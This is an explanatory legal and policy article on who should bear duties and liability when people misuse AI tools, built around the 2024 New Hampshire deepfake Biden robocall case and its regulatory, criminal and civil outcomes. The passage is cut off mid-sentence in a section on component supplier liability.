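# Allocating Duties for AI Misuse Among Developers, Resellers, Users, Carriers and Platforms

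## The parties between an AI model and its victim

When someone uses an AI tool to defraud, impersonate or abuse another person, several firms are usually involved. One trained the model, another may have sold access to it, and others carried the output to the victim. Allocating duties for AI misuse means deciding, in law and public policy, which of these firms should have to prevent such harm and which should pay for it afterwards. Few people dispute that the wrongdoer should be held responsible, but they disagree about the firms, each of which can usually point to another that was closer to the harm or could have stopped it more easily.

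Voice cloning over the telephone is the fullest worked example. Voice cloning produces synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. In January 2024, a call faking President Joe Biden's voice passed through a chain of firms on its way to voters in New Hampshire. Over the next two years, a regulator, a criminal jury and a federal court each dealt with part of that chain.

That case concerned an election, but most misuse of this kind is for money. The Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026) describes a New York man who was sentenced to prison in June 2025 for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. The families say that AI imitated a relative in trouble. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the FBI's internet crime report for 2025 was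 the first to count AI-related scams separately, and it lists 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, out of nearly $21 billion for all cyber-enabled crime.

The $893 million covers AI-related scams in general, not just voice cloning, and includes those that use fake social media profiles, forged identity documents and fabricated videos. Investment scams account for $632 million of the total, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That leaves roughly $261 million for everything else, including the "family in distress" calls that AARP, the American organization for older people, lists among the schemes covered. The FBI acknowledges that the total may be too low, since it is based on complaints that mention AI, and people fooled by a good voice clone presumably don't always know that AI was involved.

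### The roles, and two kinds of responsibility

A model developer trains an AI model and releases it or sells access to it. A voice cloning vendor sells a tool for making synthetic speech in a particular person's voice. The vendor may run its own model or use another firm's through an API, which lets its software call that model over the internet, usually for a fee per use. A reseller buys access to a model or a phone network and sells it on, often under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its own product or business, such as a bank that answers its customer line with a synthetic voice. The end user is the person who gives the tool its instructions, including the wrongdoer in a case of misuse.

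The originating carrier is the phone company that first puts a customer's call onto the public network. A platform is a service that hosts or spreads what others make, such as a social network, an app store or an advertising network.

The law can impose two kinds of responsibility on any of these parties. A duty to prevent requires a party to take certain steps in advance, and a regulator can punish a failure to take them even if no one was harmed. Liability after harm requires a party to pay for an injury that has already happened. When a party is liable because it helped, enabled or profited from someone else's wrong, lawyers call this secondary liability. The New Hampshire case produced both duties and liability, though not always for the same parties.

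### Kramer, who planned the calls

Steve Kramer is a political consultant who claims to have worked on campaigns in 38 states. The fullest account of what he did is in the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, fined him. On Friday, January 19, 2024, four days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, Kramer asked a calling firm for a Sunday-night robocall to about 25,000 numbers. He wrote the script, which urged Democrats to "save your vote for the November election," as though voting in the primary would use it up. He included the word "malarkey" because listeners would associate it with Biden.

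Kramer also needed a telephone number for spoofing, which means showing a false caller ID to the person called. He wanted a number with a New Hampshire area code, because people are more likely to answer a local call, and he wanted it to belong to someone connected to the campaign asking Democrats to write in Biden's name (Biden was not on the ballot). He searched federal campaign filings and found the treasurer of the political committee behind that campaign. She was Kathleen Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, and she knew nothing about his plan.

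The calls were due to start at 6:15 on Sunday evening. At about 6:17 a stranger rang Sullivan to ask about the political call he had just received from her number. She had received ten more calls by eight o'clock, and she left a restaurant dinner to begin undoing the damage. The scheme's victims therefore included the voters who heard the message, the president whose voice it imitated, and Sullivan, who had to field complaints about it.

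Kramer knew everything about the calls and could have called them off at any moment. He has defended himself by citing his motive. Fortune (2024) reported that he told the Associated Press he had made a New Year's resolution to do something about the slow pace of AI regulation, and that timing the calls just before the primary gave him "a way to wake up the whole country." His conduct at the time only partly fits that explanation. Vermont Public's *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024) reports that when the news broke on Monday, Kramer sent the man who had made the recording a link to an article with the message "Shhhhhhh," and then told him to delete their emails. Kramer says he planned to keep quiet until after the South Carolina primary, and a person staging a public warning might want to choose when to reveal it, but the request to delete the emails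 is harder to explain that way.

### Carpenter and ElevenLabs, who supplied the voice

Kramer got the recording from an acquaintance, Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician who was handy with AI tools. Kramer emailed him the script at 8:57 on Saturday morning and had two finished versions by 10:13. Carpenter said the job took under 20 minutes and cost him $1, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him to make fake*. Kramer paid him $150 through his father's payment account.

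Carpenter was strictly the end user, because he gave the tool its instructions, but the plan was Kramer's. Carpenter had the script, so he knew that a fake Biden voice would tell people not to vote in the primary. He says that he thought Kramer worked for Biden and that he did not know how Kramer would distribute the audio. Kramer has confirmed that Carpenter did not know about the distribution. "I created the gun. I didn't shoot it," Carpenter told the Associated Press. He could have asked what the recording was for, or declined to make it. The FCC took his evidence and fined others, and the voters who later sued did not name him as a defendant.

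The tool came from ElevenLabs, a voice cloning vendor that makes its own models, so developer and vendor were the same firm here. Nothing in the record suggests that ElevenLabs knew of the recording before the calls went out. Its rules allowed clones of politicians' voices if the clip was plainly humor or parody. It also required a credit card from anyone who wanted to clone a voice, so it held at least some information about who its customer was. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports both requirements, and also that five of the company's 40 staff worked on content moderation. ElevenLabs was the only firm in the chain that could have refused to make the voice. It would have had to decide based on the voice and the script, since the false number and the list of voters were added later and elsewhere.

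ElevenLabs offered a public classifier to detect clips made with its own software. When Bloomberg's reporters submitted a recording of the call, the classifier gave a 2% likelihood that the clip came from ElevenLabs. Pindrop, a voice-fraud detection company, removed the noise and silences and compared the audio, in quarter-second pieces, with samples from more than 100 speech systems. It concluded that ElevenLabs' software had almost certainly made the voice, and the same classifier gave 84% for Pindrop's cleaned-up version. Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, also ran a copy through the classifier and judged ElevenLabs the likely source, so the result evidently depended on the copy. The telephone audio had lost some of the information that the classifier needed. A carrier or voter who had only the sound of the call could not have relied on such a tool that evening.

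The consequences for ElevenLabs were minor. It suspended the account of the user behind the recording after Pindrop published its finding. In the same week, it announced $80 million in new investment at a valuation of $1.1 billion. The FCC's order against Kramer mentions the company only as the source of the software, and the voters left it out of their lawsuit. More than two years later, in April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire wrote to ElevenLabs and three other voice cloning companies to ask what they do to deter scammers, but her letter carried no penalty.

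Geoffrey Starks, then an FCC commissioner, thought the scheme might have done less harm without the cloned voice. The *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (2024) attributes the danger to the combination of an easily copied voice and a carrier that let the calls through unchecked. It adds in a footnote that voter suppression by robocall predates voice cloning, and cites a fine of more than $5 million over calls made in 2020. The clone was cheap and made the message more persuasive, but the scheme did not depend on it.

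### Voice Broadcasting and Life, who placed the calls

Kramer was a client of Voice Broadcasting Corp., which sells calling campaigns. A customer supplies a recording and a list of numbers, and the firm dials them. Voice Broadcasting placed the calls over the equipment of Life Corp., a company under the same ownership, and Life bought access to the public telephone network from carriers. In the terms used above, both companies were resellers, though of telephone service rather than AI.

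The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan voting organization, and three New Hampshire voters sued Kramer, the two calling firms and Lingo Telecom. The main factual dispute was how much the calling firms knew. The firms said that Kramer alone was responsible for the content. Kramer agreed, and said in an interview that the company he used had no knowledge of it. But Voice Broadcasting had proposed adding a sentence at the end of the recording, in a different voice, that told listeners how to opt out of future calls by phoning a number, which was Sullivan's. The judge inferred that someone at the firm must have listened to the recording or read it to notice that it lacked an opt-out notice, and in March 2025 refused to dismiss the claims (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, *Order*, 2025). At that stage a court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling settled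 only that the case could continue. Knowing what the recording said also doesn't establish that the firm knew Biden had not spoken the words, or that Sullivan had not agreed to the use of her number.

The calling firms were nonetheless well placed to stop the campaign, and a telephone call to Sullivan's number would have been enough to do so. Voice Broadcasting had the recording, the voter list, the schedule and the caller ID number before the first call went out, and no other company in the chain had all four.

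Consequences came in two stages. On February 6, 2024, New Hampshire's attorney general and a task force of state attorneys general each ordered Life to cease and desist. Then in May 2025, two months after losing their motion, both firms settled with the voters. The terms are in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025), an agreement that a judge can enforce as a court order:

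- The firms acknowledge that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters."
- They must staff a compliance team throughout legal dialing hours and train it to recognize deceptive messages.
- They must hold a signed declaration for each caller ID number, and run an automated check that the client who signed it is the client using the number.
- An employee must listen to each recording and approve the campaign before the calls go out.
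- If that review turns up spoofed numbers or intimidating calls, the firms must cancel the contract without a refund, refuse the client's business in future and alert the authorities.

The firms paid no damages, and each side paid its own legal costs. The suit over past harm ended in duties for future conduct, which closely match the measures that would have caught Kramer. These duties bind only two companies, both under one owner, so a consultant with the same plan could go to another calling firm that had never agreed to anything similar.

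### Lingo Telecom, which put calls onto the network

Lingo Telecom was an originating carrier for the campaign. Carriers in the United States must attach an attestation to the internet-based calls they originate. This is a signed statement of how well the carrier knows the caller and the caller's right to use the number shown. Level A means the carrier knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number, while Level B means it knows the customer but has not verified that link. Level C means the carrier has no relationship with whoever started the call, which is typical of traffic arriving from abroad.

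Lingo signed Life's calls at level A. Life had been its customer for 16 years, but Lingo relied on Life's own certification of the numbers, so by these definitions the calls merited a B at best. The false A mattered because carriers further down the line use the level, among other signals, to decide which calls to block or mark as suspicious.

In February 2024 the FCC ordered Lingo to stop originating unlawful robocalls and told all other U.S. carriers that they could refuse Lingo's traffic if the problem persisted beyond 48 hours. For a telephone company, that is arguably a more serious threat than a fine. In May the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) proposed a $2 million fine for breaking the signing rules. Those rules imposed a duty to prevent, so the FCC did not have to show what Lingo knew about the recording or that any voter had believed it.

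Several different counts of the calls are in circulation, and the court's does not match the FCC's.

| Calls | What the number counts | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 9,581 | All calls that Voice Broadcasting placed with the fake message and Sullivan's number | The FCC's total for the campaign |
| 3,978 | Calls that Lingo put onto the network, from its own records | The FCC's figure for Lingo's share |
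| 2,000 | Lingo calls that FCC staff individually verified | At $1,000 each, the proposed $2 million fine |
| 13,235 | Calls from Life showing Sullivan's number, in a late disclosure by Lingo | The FCC had no time to check it and left it out |

The court's "approximately 10,000" rounds up the campaign total of 9,581 calls. In a footnote, the judge wrote that the FCC had attributed all 9,581 to Lingo, but he appears to have misread the notice, in which the FCC attributed 3,978 calls to Lingo and fined it for 2,000. The later figure of 13,235 is hard to explain because it exceeds the campaign total. The plaintiffs adopted it, but the FCC kept to 3,978 when it settled with Lingo three months later.

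The FCC held in one passage of its notice that proper customer checks could potentially have limited the consequences of the scheme, and in another that they would likely have exposed the hoax and prevented what followed. The first claim is safer because, if Lingo originated only 3,978 of the 9,581 calls, about 5,600 reached the network by another route. Proper checks by Lingo would not have stopped those calls unless it had also raised an alarm.

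Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million, half the proposed sum. Under the FCC's *Order* (2024), it also agreed to appoint a senior compliance officer and follow new procedures for signing calls. It admitted how it had come to sign the calls at level A, but only for the purposes of FCC enforcement. The voters dropped their claims against Lingo by agreement in March 2025.

### What Kramer owes

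Kramer had told Carpenter that nobody could trace the call because the number was false. Investigators traced it within weeks using traceback, which means following a suspicious call from carrier to carrier back to its source. An industry group led them to Lingo, Lingo named Life, and Life identified Kramer as the client in its reply to an FCC subpoena, dated February 7.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was serious. The fine was for displaying a false number. The federal Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 forbids transmitting misleading caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm, and the FCC used the cloned voice as evidence of that intent. Inside Global Tech's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for AI-based deepfake robocalls* (2024) pointed out that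 the FCC accused neither Kramer nor Lingo of breaking the main federal robocall law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The FCC had confirmed only on February 8, after the calls, that the act's limits on artificial voices extend to AI-made ones. If Kramer had used the same clone but shown his own number, the FCC would have needed a different legal basis for the fine.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer. The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) announced 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate, one of each for every voter it had identified as receiving the call. Kramer admitted at trial that he was behind the calls, but argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary, which made it only a straw poll. In June 2025 a Belknap County jury acquitted him on all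 charges (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). Juries do not give reasons for such verdicts, so it is not known whether the straw-poll argument persuaded this one.

The voters' lawsuit continued regardless, since it rested on other statutes and a lower standard of proof. Kramer never answered it. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge treated him as responsible for what the calling firms had done on his behalf. The judge calculated damages of $500 per voter under the federal robocall law and $1,000 under each of two state election laws, then tripled them because Kramer had acted knowingly, for a total of $7,500 per voter, or $22,500 for the three. Each voter had recognized the call as a fake and voted anyway, so the money was a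 sum fixed by statute for receiving an unlawful call. The final order, on November 21, 2025, also banned Kramer from doing anything similar nationwide.

These outcomes are weaker precedents than one might expect from the sums involved. Kramer did not contest the FCC's fine or the civil suit, and Lingo and the two calling firms settled. The only full trial was the criminal one, in which Kramer was acquitted.

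The FCC gave the political consultant 30 days to pay its $6 million fine for deepfake robocalls before collection would pass to the Department of Justice, according to Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls*. In December 2025, Insurance Journal reported that he had refused to pay the fine and would not pay the $22,500 from the civil suit either. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he wrote of the suit. The plaintiffs' lawyers said they would consider further action if he did not pay.

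## The case for holding only the wrongdoer liable

The simplest allocation puts all the responsibility on the person who chose to do harm. On this view Kramer should answer for the New Hampshire calls, and ElevenLabs, the calling firms and Lingo should not, unless they knowingly joined his plan. He decided to lie to voters, wrote the message and picked the number the calls would appear to come from, while the firms sold him services they sell to everyone.

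The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described the underlying principle in *Causation in the Law* (1959). When someone freely and deliberately does harm with what another person provided, courts usually treat that choice as the cause and don't trace the harm back to the provider. Carpenter's remark about making the gun but not firing it relies on the same idea, though it fits him rather badly because he had read the script. The idea fits the seller of a general-purpose tool much better.

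Most uses of synthetic voice tools are lawful, such as narrating audiobooks, dubbing films and helping people speak again after losing their voice to illness. A vendor often cannot tell from the text and voice alone whether a use is criminal, because a frightened grandson asking for bail money could be a character in a radio play.

Defenders of this view also worry that suppliers who are liable for strangers' crimes will stop selling useful products. Carpenter's recording cost him $1. Suppose that one clip in 10,000 is used in a fraud that takes $20,000, and that the vendor has to repay it. The expected liability is $2 a clip, twice the price, so the vendor would have to charge much more, screen everyone heavily or close the service. Supporters of supplier liability can reply that a price that excludes $2 of harm is too low. But the vendor doesn't collect the full benefit of its product either,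 since a person who has lost their voice may value a clone at far more than they pay for it. A firm that bears all of the harm and receives only part of the benefit will withdraw some products that are worth having. The strength of this argument depends on the rate of misuse, which is only illustrative here. At one clip in a million, the expected liability falls to two cents, and the argument is much weaker.

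### The White House framework and Congress

The Trump administration adopted part of this view in March 2026. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of legislative recommendations, asked Congress to stop states from penalizing AI developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models." It also asked Congress to strengthen law enforcement against AI impersonation scams that target older people. Together, the two requests favor pursuing scammers rather than the developers whose tools they use.

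The framework gives no specific reason for protecting developers from penalties for other people's crimes. Its general reason for keeping states from regulating AI development is that development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. This supports federal rules over state ones, but someone could accept it and still want a federal law that penalized developers for such crimes.

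The protection is also narrower than the view described above, because it covers developers but not resellers or carriers, and restricts states but not Congress. New Hampshire could not fine ElevenLabs for Carpenter's recording, but it could still act against Life Corp.

States would keep their general fraud and consumer protection laws, and could enforce them against developers as well as users. It is unclear where this power would end and the bar on punishing developers for other people's crimes would begin. Suppose a state used its consumer protection law to fine a voice cloning vendor that had ignored repeated reports of scams. The vendor would say the state was punishing it for its customers' crimes, and the state would say it was punishing the vendor's own neglect.

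The law firm Alston & Bird finds it unclear how much state law the clause would displace. Another firm, Proskauer, describes the clause as "something like a liability shield" and contrasts it with Section 230, the federal law that bars courts from treating online platforms as the publishers of what their users post. The White House proposal would instead limit the penalties states can impose. The word "penalize" leaves open whether a victim could still sue a developer for compensation, which is not normally considered a penalty.

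Congress has considered several versions of these ideas:

- In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a three-year override of state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- A discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, summarized by Rep. Obernolte's office, would double the maximum fines for several kinds of fraud and for money laundering from $1 million to $2 million. It would also increase penalties when the offender uses AI.
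- By September, three senators were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws but give developers of the most advanced models a duty to design against catastrophic risks, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. One of the three, Ted Cruz, described the risks as biological or nuclear, so the duty would presumably not reach a cloned voice used to rob a family.
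- In October, a House Democrat went the other way with a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

None of these had become law by early December 2026. The Great American AI Act's fraud provisions come closest to the view that only the wrongdoer should be liable, because they increase the penalties for the crime and impose no duties on the supplier.

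### Who counts as the caller

A law that punishes only the wrongdoer has to define who that is, and a robocall may involve a planner, someone who creates the voice, a dialing firm and a carrier. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the called party's prior consent, and in February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial." Kramer's message was a recording, so the Act would have covered it as "prerecorded" anyway. The ruling matters more for AI agents that generate their speech during the call.

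The $500 per voter in the judgment against Kramer is the act's minimum for an unlawful call, and a recipient who lost more can sue for the actual loss. At the tripled rate of $1,500 per call, the 9,581 New Hampshire calls could have cost up to $14.4 million. Only three voters sued, however, and the true maximum was probably lower because the FCC exempts some noncommercial calls to home landlines.

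The FCC's reading is also less secure than it was in 2024. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the act in private lawsuits. A judge could now decide that a cloned voice is not "artificial," although the ordinary meaning of the word makes that unlikely.

To identify the caller, the FCC looks at all the circumstances. It asks who physically placed the call, and whether anyone else was "so involved in placing the call as to be deemed to have initiated ..." In a 2015 order, it applied this test to apps that sent text messages inviting people to join. It treated the video-messaging app Glide as the sender because Glide texted a user's contacts by default. It did not treat TextMe as the sender, because TextMe's users chose the recipients and pressed a button to send the invitations.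 The FCC added that knowingly letting clients use a calling platform for unlawful purposes could count against the platform.

Although Kramer never dialed a number, he wrote the script, commissioned the voice, chose Sullivan's number and directed the calling firm. The FCC found on those facts that he had initiated the calls, according to Perkins Coie's *FCC Fines Telecom That Transmitted AI-Generated Deepfake Robocalls Impersonating President Biden* (2024).

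Voice Broadcasting is harder to classify as a wrongdoer or a supplier. It placed the calls, so it meets the first part of the test more easily than Kramer does. It could argue that it resembles TextMe, since the client chose the message, the recipients and the time. But Voice Broadcasting had proposed the opt-out sentence, and the court let the voters' claims against it continue. A firm may therefore count as a caller even if it did not make up any of the lie.

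Whether a company that sells AI voice agents counts as a caller depends on what it controls. If it only supplies speech through an API and its client does the dialing, it is in much the same position as ElevenLabs and has not placed a call. If its system dials the client's list and reads out the client's script, it looks more like Voice Broadcasting. If the client supplies only a goal, such as collecting overdue payments, and the system decides when to call and what to say, the company controls much of what Kramer controlled and would struggle to present itself as a bystander. The client might count as a caller too, since the test allows more than one.

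### Prosecutions of people who misuse AI

Prosecutors can convict individual users without holding any supplier liable. James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was convicted on April 7, 2026, under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law against publishing intimate images, including AI forgeries, without consent. Prosecutors believe he is the first person convicted under the law. He harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated images and posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. In September he was sentenced to 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

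Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. Defenders of the wrongdoer-only view can fairly argue that if any one supplier had refused him, he would still have had plenty of others. His case was unusually easy to solve because he was harassing women who knew him. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that experts warn such prosecutions are becoming more difficult.

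Another Ohio man, Austin Pittman, was sentenced to 14 years in prison for distributing child sexual abuse material and using AI to alter images of real children. The Justice Department's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison* traces the investigation to several tip-line reports about his activity on Kik, a messaging app. Most reports to the national tip line come from online services, which the law requires to report such material when they learn of it. Prosecutors prosecuted only the user, but they rely heavily on these services to find such users.

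In the largest case, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges on November 5, 2026, against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit over a corporate fraud scheme that allegedly took more than $129 million from companies around the world. The title of the Justice Department's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. Police arrested two of the men in Spain and one in the United Kingdom, and US extradition requests were pending.

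According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. An employee, often in accounting, would get an email that appeared to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential deal. The group then called the employee by phone or video, using AI to imitate the executive's voice and sometimes face. They told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm, who was another impostor and gave instructions for wiring the money. Soall allegedly kept a handwritten script for this part, titled "Lawyer Call," so the cloned voice was only one step in the fraud.

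No court has tested these allegations. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) adds that the money went to accounts in nine countries before the group converted it into cryptocurrency. Prosecutors itemized losses for six victims, totaling about $31.9 million. They did not disclose which AI tools the group used or whether they had recovered any of the money.

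### Whether punishment deters

The economist Gary Becker proposed a simple model of deterrence in 1968. A person who thinks only about costs and benefits will avoid a crime if

*chance of punishment × cost of the penalty to the offender > gain from the crime*

Take a gain of $20,000, about what the three New Hampshire families in the earlier example lost to a "family in distress" scam. Assume that the offender would give up $50,000 to avoid a year in prison. The penalty needed for deterrence then depends on the chance of punishment:

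| Chance of punishment | Penalty needed to cancel a $20,000 gain | Equivalent time in prison |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,000,000 | 40 years |
| 2% | $1,000,000 | 20 years |
| 10% | $200,000 | 4 years |
| 50% | $40,000 | About 10 months |

Each wire fraud count in the New York case carries a maximum sentence of twenty years. If the chance of punishment is 2%, even that sentence only offsets the gain from a $20,000 theft. Confiscating the stolen money on conviction barely helps, since it lowers the required penalty from $1 million to $980,000. Offsetting a $10 million gain would take a penalty worth $500 million.

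The chance that an offender will be punished is unknown. The Justice Department (2026) announced on November 24 that a crackdown on scams had targeted more than 800 defendants, with action in over 400 cases since March. The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025. The chance of punishment can't be calculated from these figures because one offender can have hundreds of victims, many victims never complain, and the crackdown covered fraud of every kind.

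Fines work even less well against people who cannot pay them. The Great American AI Act would double the maximum fine to $2 million. If the chance of punishment is 2%, that adds $20,000 to the expected penalty for someone who can pay. An offender with only $30,000 would lose $30,000 under either maximum, so the expected fine stays at $600. Collecting can be difficult even when the offender is known, as with Kramer, who has refused to pay his $6 million fine.

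Distance weakens prison sentences in a similar way. If investigators identify 2% of offenders but can bring only half of them to trial because the rest are abroad, the chance of punishment falls to 1% and the required sentence doubles to 40 years. The defendants in the New York case were arrested in countries with extradition treaties with the United States, but for a caller in a country that refuses to cooperate, the expected sentence is close to zero however long the maximum.

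Real offenders do not always calculate like this. The FCC had fined one political robocaller nearly $10 million in 2020 and two others about $5 million in 2023, yet Kramer went ahead in January 2024. Strahler faced misdemeanor charges in January 2025 and continued to stalk his first victim after his release, according to A&E Crime + Investigation. Being caught was not enough to deter him. The prospect of a 15-year sentence might have been, but he had little reason to expect one at the time.

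### Better tracing as the remedy

Defenders of the view can accept all of this and still reject supplier liability, arguing that if too few offenders are punished, the government should catch more of them. Raising the chance of punishment from 2% to 10% cuts the required sentence in the table from 20 years to four. In a 2013 review of deterrence research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much better evidence that likely capture deters crime than that longer sentences do.

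The New Hampshire case, in which traceback led to Kramer within weeks, supports them up to a point. Tracing also avoids much of the problem of suppliers withholding products, because the cost of keeping records and answering questions is fairly predictable, unlike the cost of repaying every victim. Lawful customers would lose some privacy, since the records would cover them too.

But tracing the wrongdoer requires suppliers' help. Lingo had to name Life, and Life had to name Kramer. For the view to work, the law would therefore have to require firms to identify their customers, keep records and respond to investigators, and punish firms that don't. The wrongdoer would still be the only one liable for the victim's loss, but firms would have duties too, which is a substantial though arguably sensible concession.

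Tracing also helps only with identifying the offender. To punish them, a court must still obtain custody or jurisdiction, and any fine must be collectible. If investigators could identify every caller but arrest only 2% of them, at most 2% would go to prison. Knowing who the thief is does not help a victim recover money that is already gone.

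## The case for placing the main duty on the model developer

People who want the main duty to fall on the developer point first to its control over the product's design. A developer or voice cloning vendor decides whether new customers must prove who they are, whether a person must consent before the software copies their voice, and whether each clip carries a mark that leads back to an account. Carriers and platforms have to deal with whatever the product generates. Supporters add that the developer earns money from every use, including criminal ones.

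Supporters of this view also point out that a developer can build a safeguard once for everyone. Lingo handled fewer than half of the New Hampshire calls, but none of the calls would have carried the cloned voice if ElevenLabs had refused to make it. Kramer could have tried another vendor, so the argument is strongest if the same duty applies to every vendor, though he could still have hired an impressionist.

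### The design-defect proposal

*Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) makes the fullest version of the argument. It deals mainly with sexual deepfakes, which are AI-made images and videos that put a real person into a sexual scene. The article argues that the alternatives are hopeless. Victims rarely find the user, who is often a teenager with no money, and Section 230 protects the platforms. Regulation may come, but slowly, as it did for cars. Americans were building gasoline cars by 1893, and the first state law requiring people to wear seat belts took effect in 1984. The article therefore asks courts to apply the existing law of products liability, under which the maker of a defective product compensates the people it injures.

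A product has a design defect if nothing went wrong in the factory but the design itself was unsafe. Courts often decide this with a risk-utility test, which asks whether the maker left out a safety measure that would have been worth its cost. For AI tools that can produce sexual deepfakes, the article proposes two such measures:

- Traceability means that the company can link a deepfake to the user who made it. It could use a registered account, a record of the user's internet address, or a watermark, which is a mark in the file that software can read.
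- Nonidentifiability means that the tool does not put recognizable people into sexual images. It could let users describe a scene in words, for example, but not upload a photograph.

A tool that draws armchairs needs neither traceability nor a safeguard against depicting identifiable people. The article is inconsistent about whether a tool that makes sexual images needs both. One passage suggests that either might be enough, but a later one calls for both. The difference matters to victims, because a tool with traceability alone would still make sexual images of them.

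A plaintiff must also show that the company owed her a duty of care. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues argue that it did, since everyone in the industry now knows how people misuse these tools. They compare the company to someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground and is liable when a child fires it. That comparison is weaker for fraud because, under Hart and Honoré's principle, a supplier is excused when someone else freely and deliberately chooses to do harm. Kramer made that kind of choice, which a child with a gun hardly does. A closer comparison might be a landlord who ignores a broken lock, since courts have sometimes held landlords liable when an intruder attacked a tenant. But a landlord already has a relationship with the tenant, and a vendor has none with the people its customers call.

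A company that built in the safeguards would not be liable even if a deepfake made with its tool hurt someone. This largely answers the worry that liability would drive useful products off the market, because the vendor in the earlier example could avoid its expected liability of $2 a clip by adopting the safeguards. However, someone harmed through a compliant tool would get nothing from its maker.

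If a company did not comply, the victim could sue for compensation or for the company's profits, which the article measures in two ways. If a vendor saved $1 million by skipping the safeguards and made $10 million from the product, a court could take only the $1 million or treat the whole $10 million as tainted and take all of it. The second measure would be a severe penalty, and according to the article, courts usually reserve it for products such as illegal drugs.

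### Wider benefits, and the move from images to voices

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues concede that courts would probably not extend this duty to political deepfakes. The First Amendment strongly protects political speech, and damage to an election falls on the public rather than on a particular plaintiff. The New Hampshire voters would therefore gain little directly from the proposal. But Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues expect that companies adding safeguards to avoid suits over sexual images will also make political fakes easier to trace.

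Whether this happens depends on how the companies comply. If a company marks everything its model produces, a faked speech will carry the mark too. But a company can also meet the proposed standard by blocking only sexual content, which would not stop political fakes. A vendor that sells only synthetic speech makes no images, so it would face no pressure from such suits.

According to the article, small obstacles should also prevent a lot of misuse. Teenagers make many sexual deepfakes with little thought for the consequences, and having to register an account may be enough to deter them. Registration is less likely to deter someone who hopes to take $20,000 from a family and can spend an afternoon getting around a check.

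If the proposal were applied to voices, traceability would carry over easily, but nonidentifiability would not, because a voice clone is meant to sound like a particular person. Someone losing their voice to illness, for example, needs a clone that sounds like them. The nearest equivalent to nonidentifiability is a consent check, in which the person reads a new script aloud before the software will copy their voice. According to the Joint Economic Committee, Consumer Reports found in 2025 that most of the leading products it examined had no technical means of confirming consent.

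A more serious difficulty is that products liability covers injury to people and damage to property, but not normally purely economic loss, which is how courts usually treat money lost to a scam. The article says that carmakers are liable for defects even when the harm is purely economic, but buyers generally recover such losses under a warranty, and a scam victim has bought nothing from the vendor. Victims of sexual deepfakes face a related problem, because courts often require a physical injury before they compensate distress. The article answers that these victims form a small, well-defined group, so allowing their claims would not open the courts to everyone. The same could be said of people who wired money after a fake call.

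U.S. law is also unsettled on whether software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over the Character.AI companion app to the extent that they arose from defects in the app itself. A European Union directive expressly includes software and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers injury, property damage and lost data, so it would not cover money lost to a scam.

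### When the maker of a part answers for the whole

A voice app may run on another firm's model, which raises the old tort question of whether a supplier is liable for harm further down the supply chain. In a mid-1990s law review article, *Reflections on Current Limits on Component and Raw Material Supplier Liability*, Mansfield asks whether a corn supplier could be liable if a distillery made the corn into whisky, a bar served the whisky, and a drunk customer drove off and injured someone.

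Most courts would say no. The usual rule is in section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow. The seller of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

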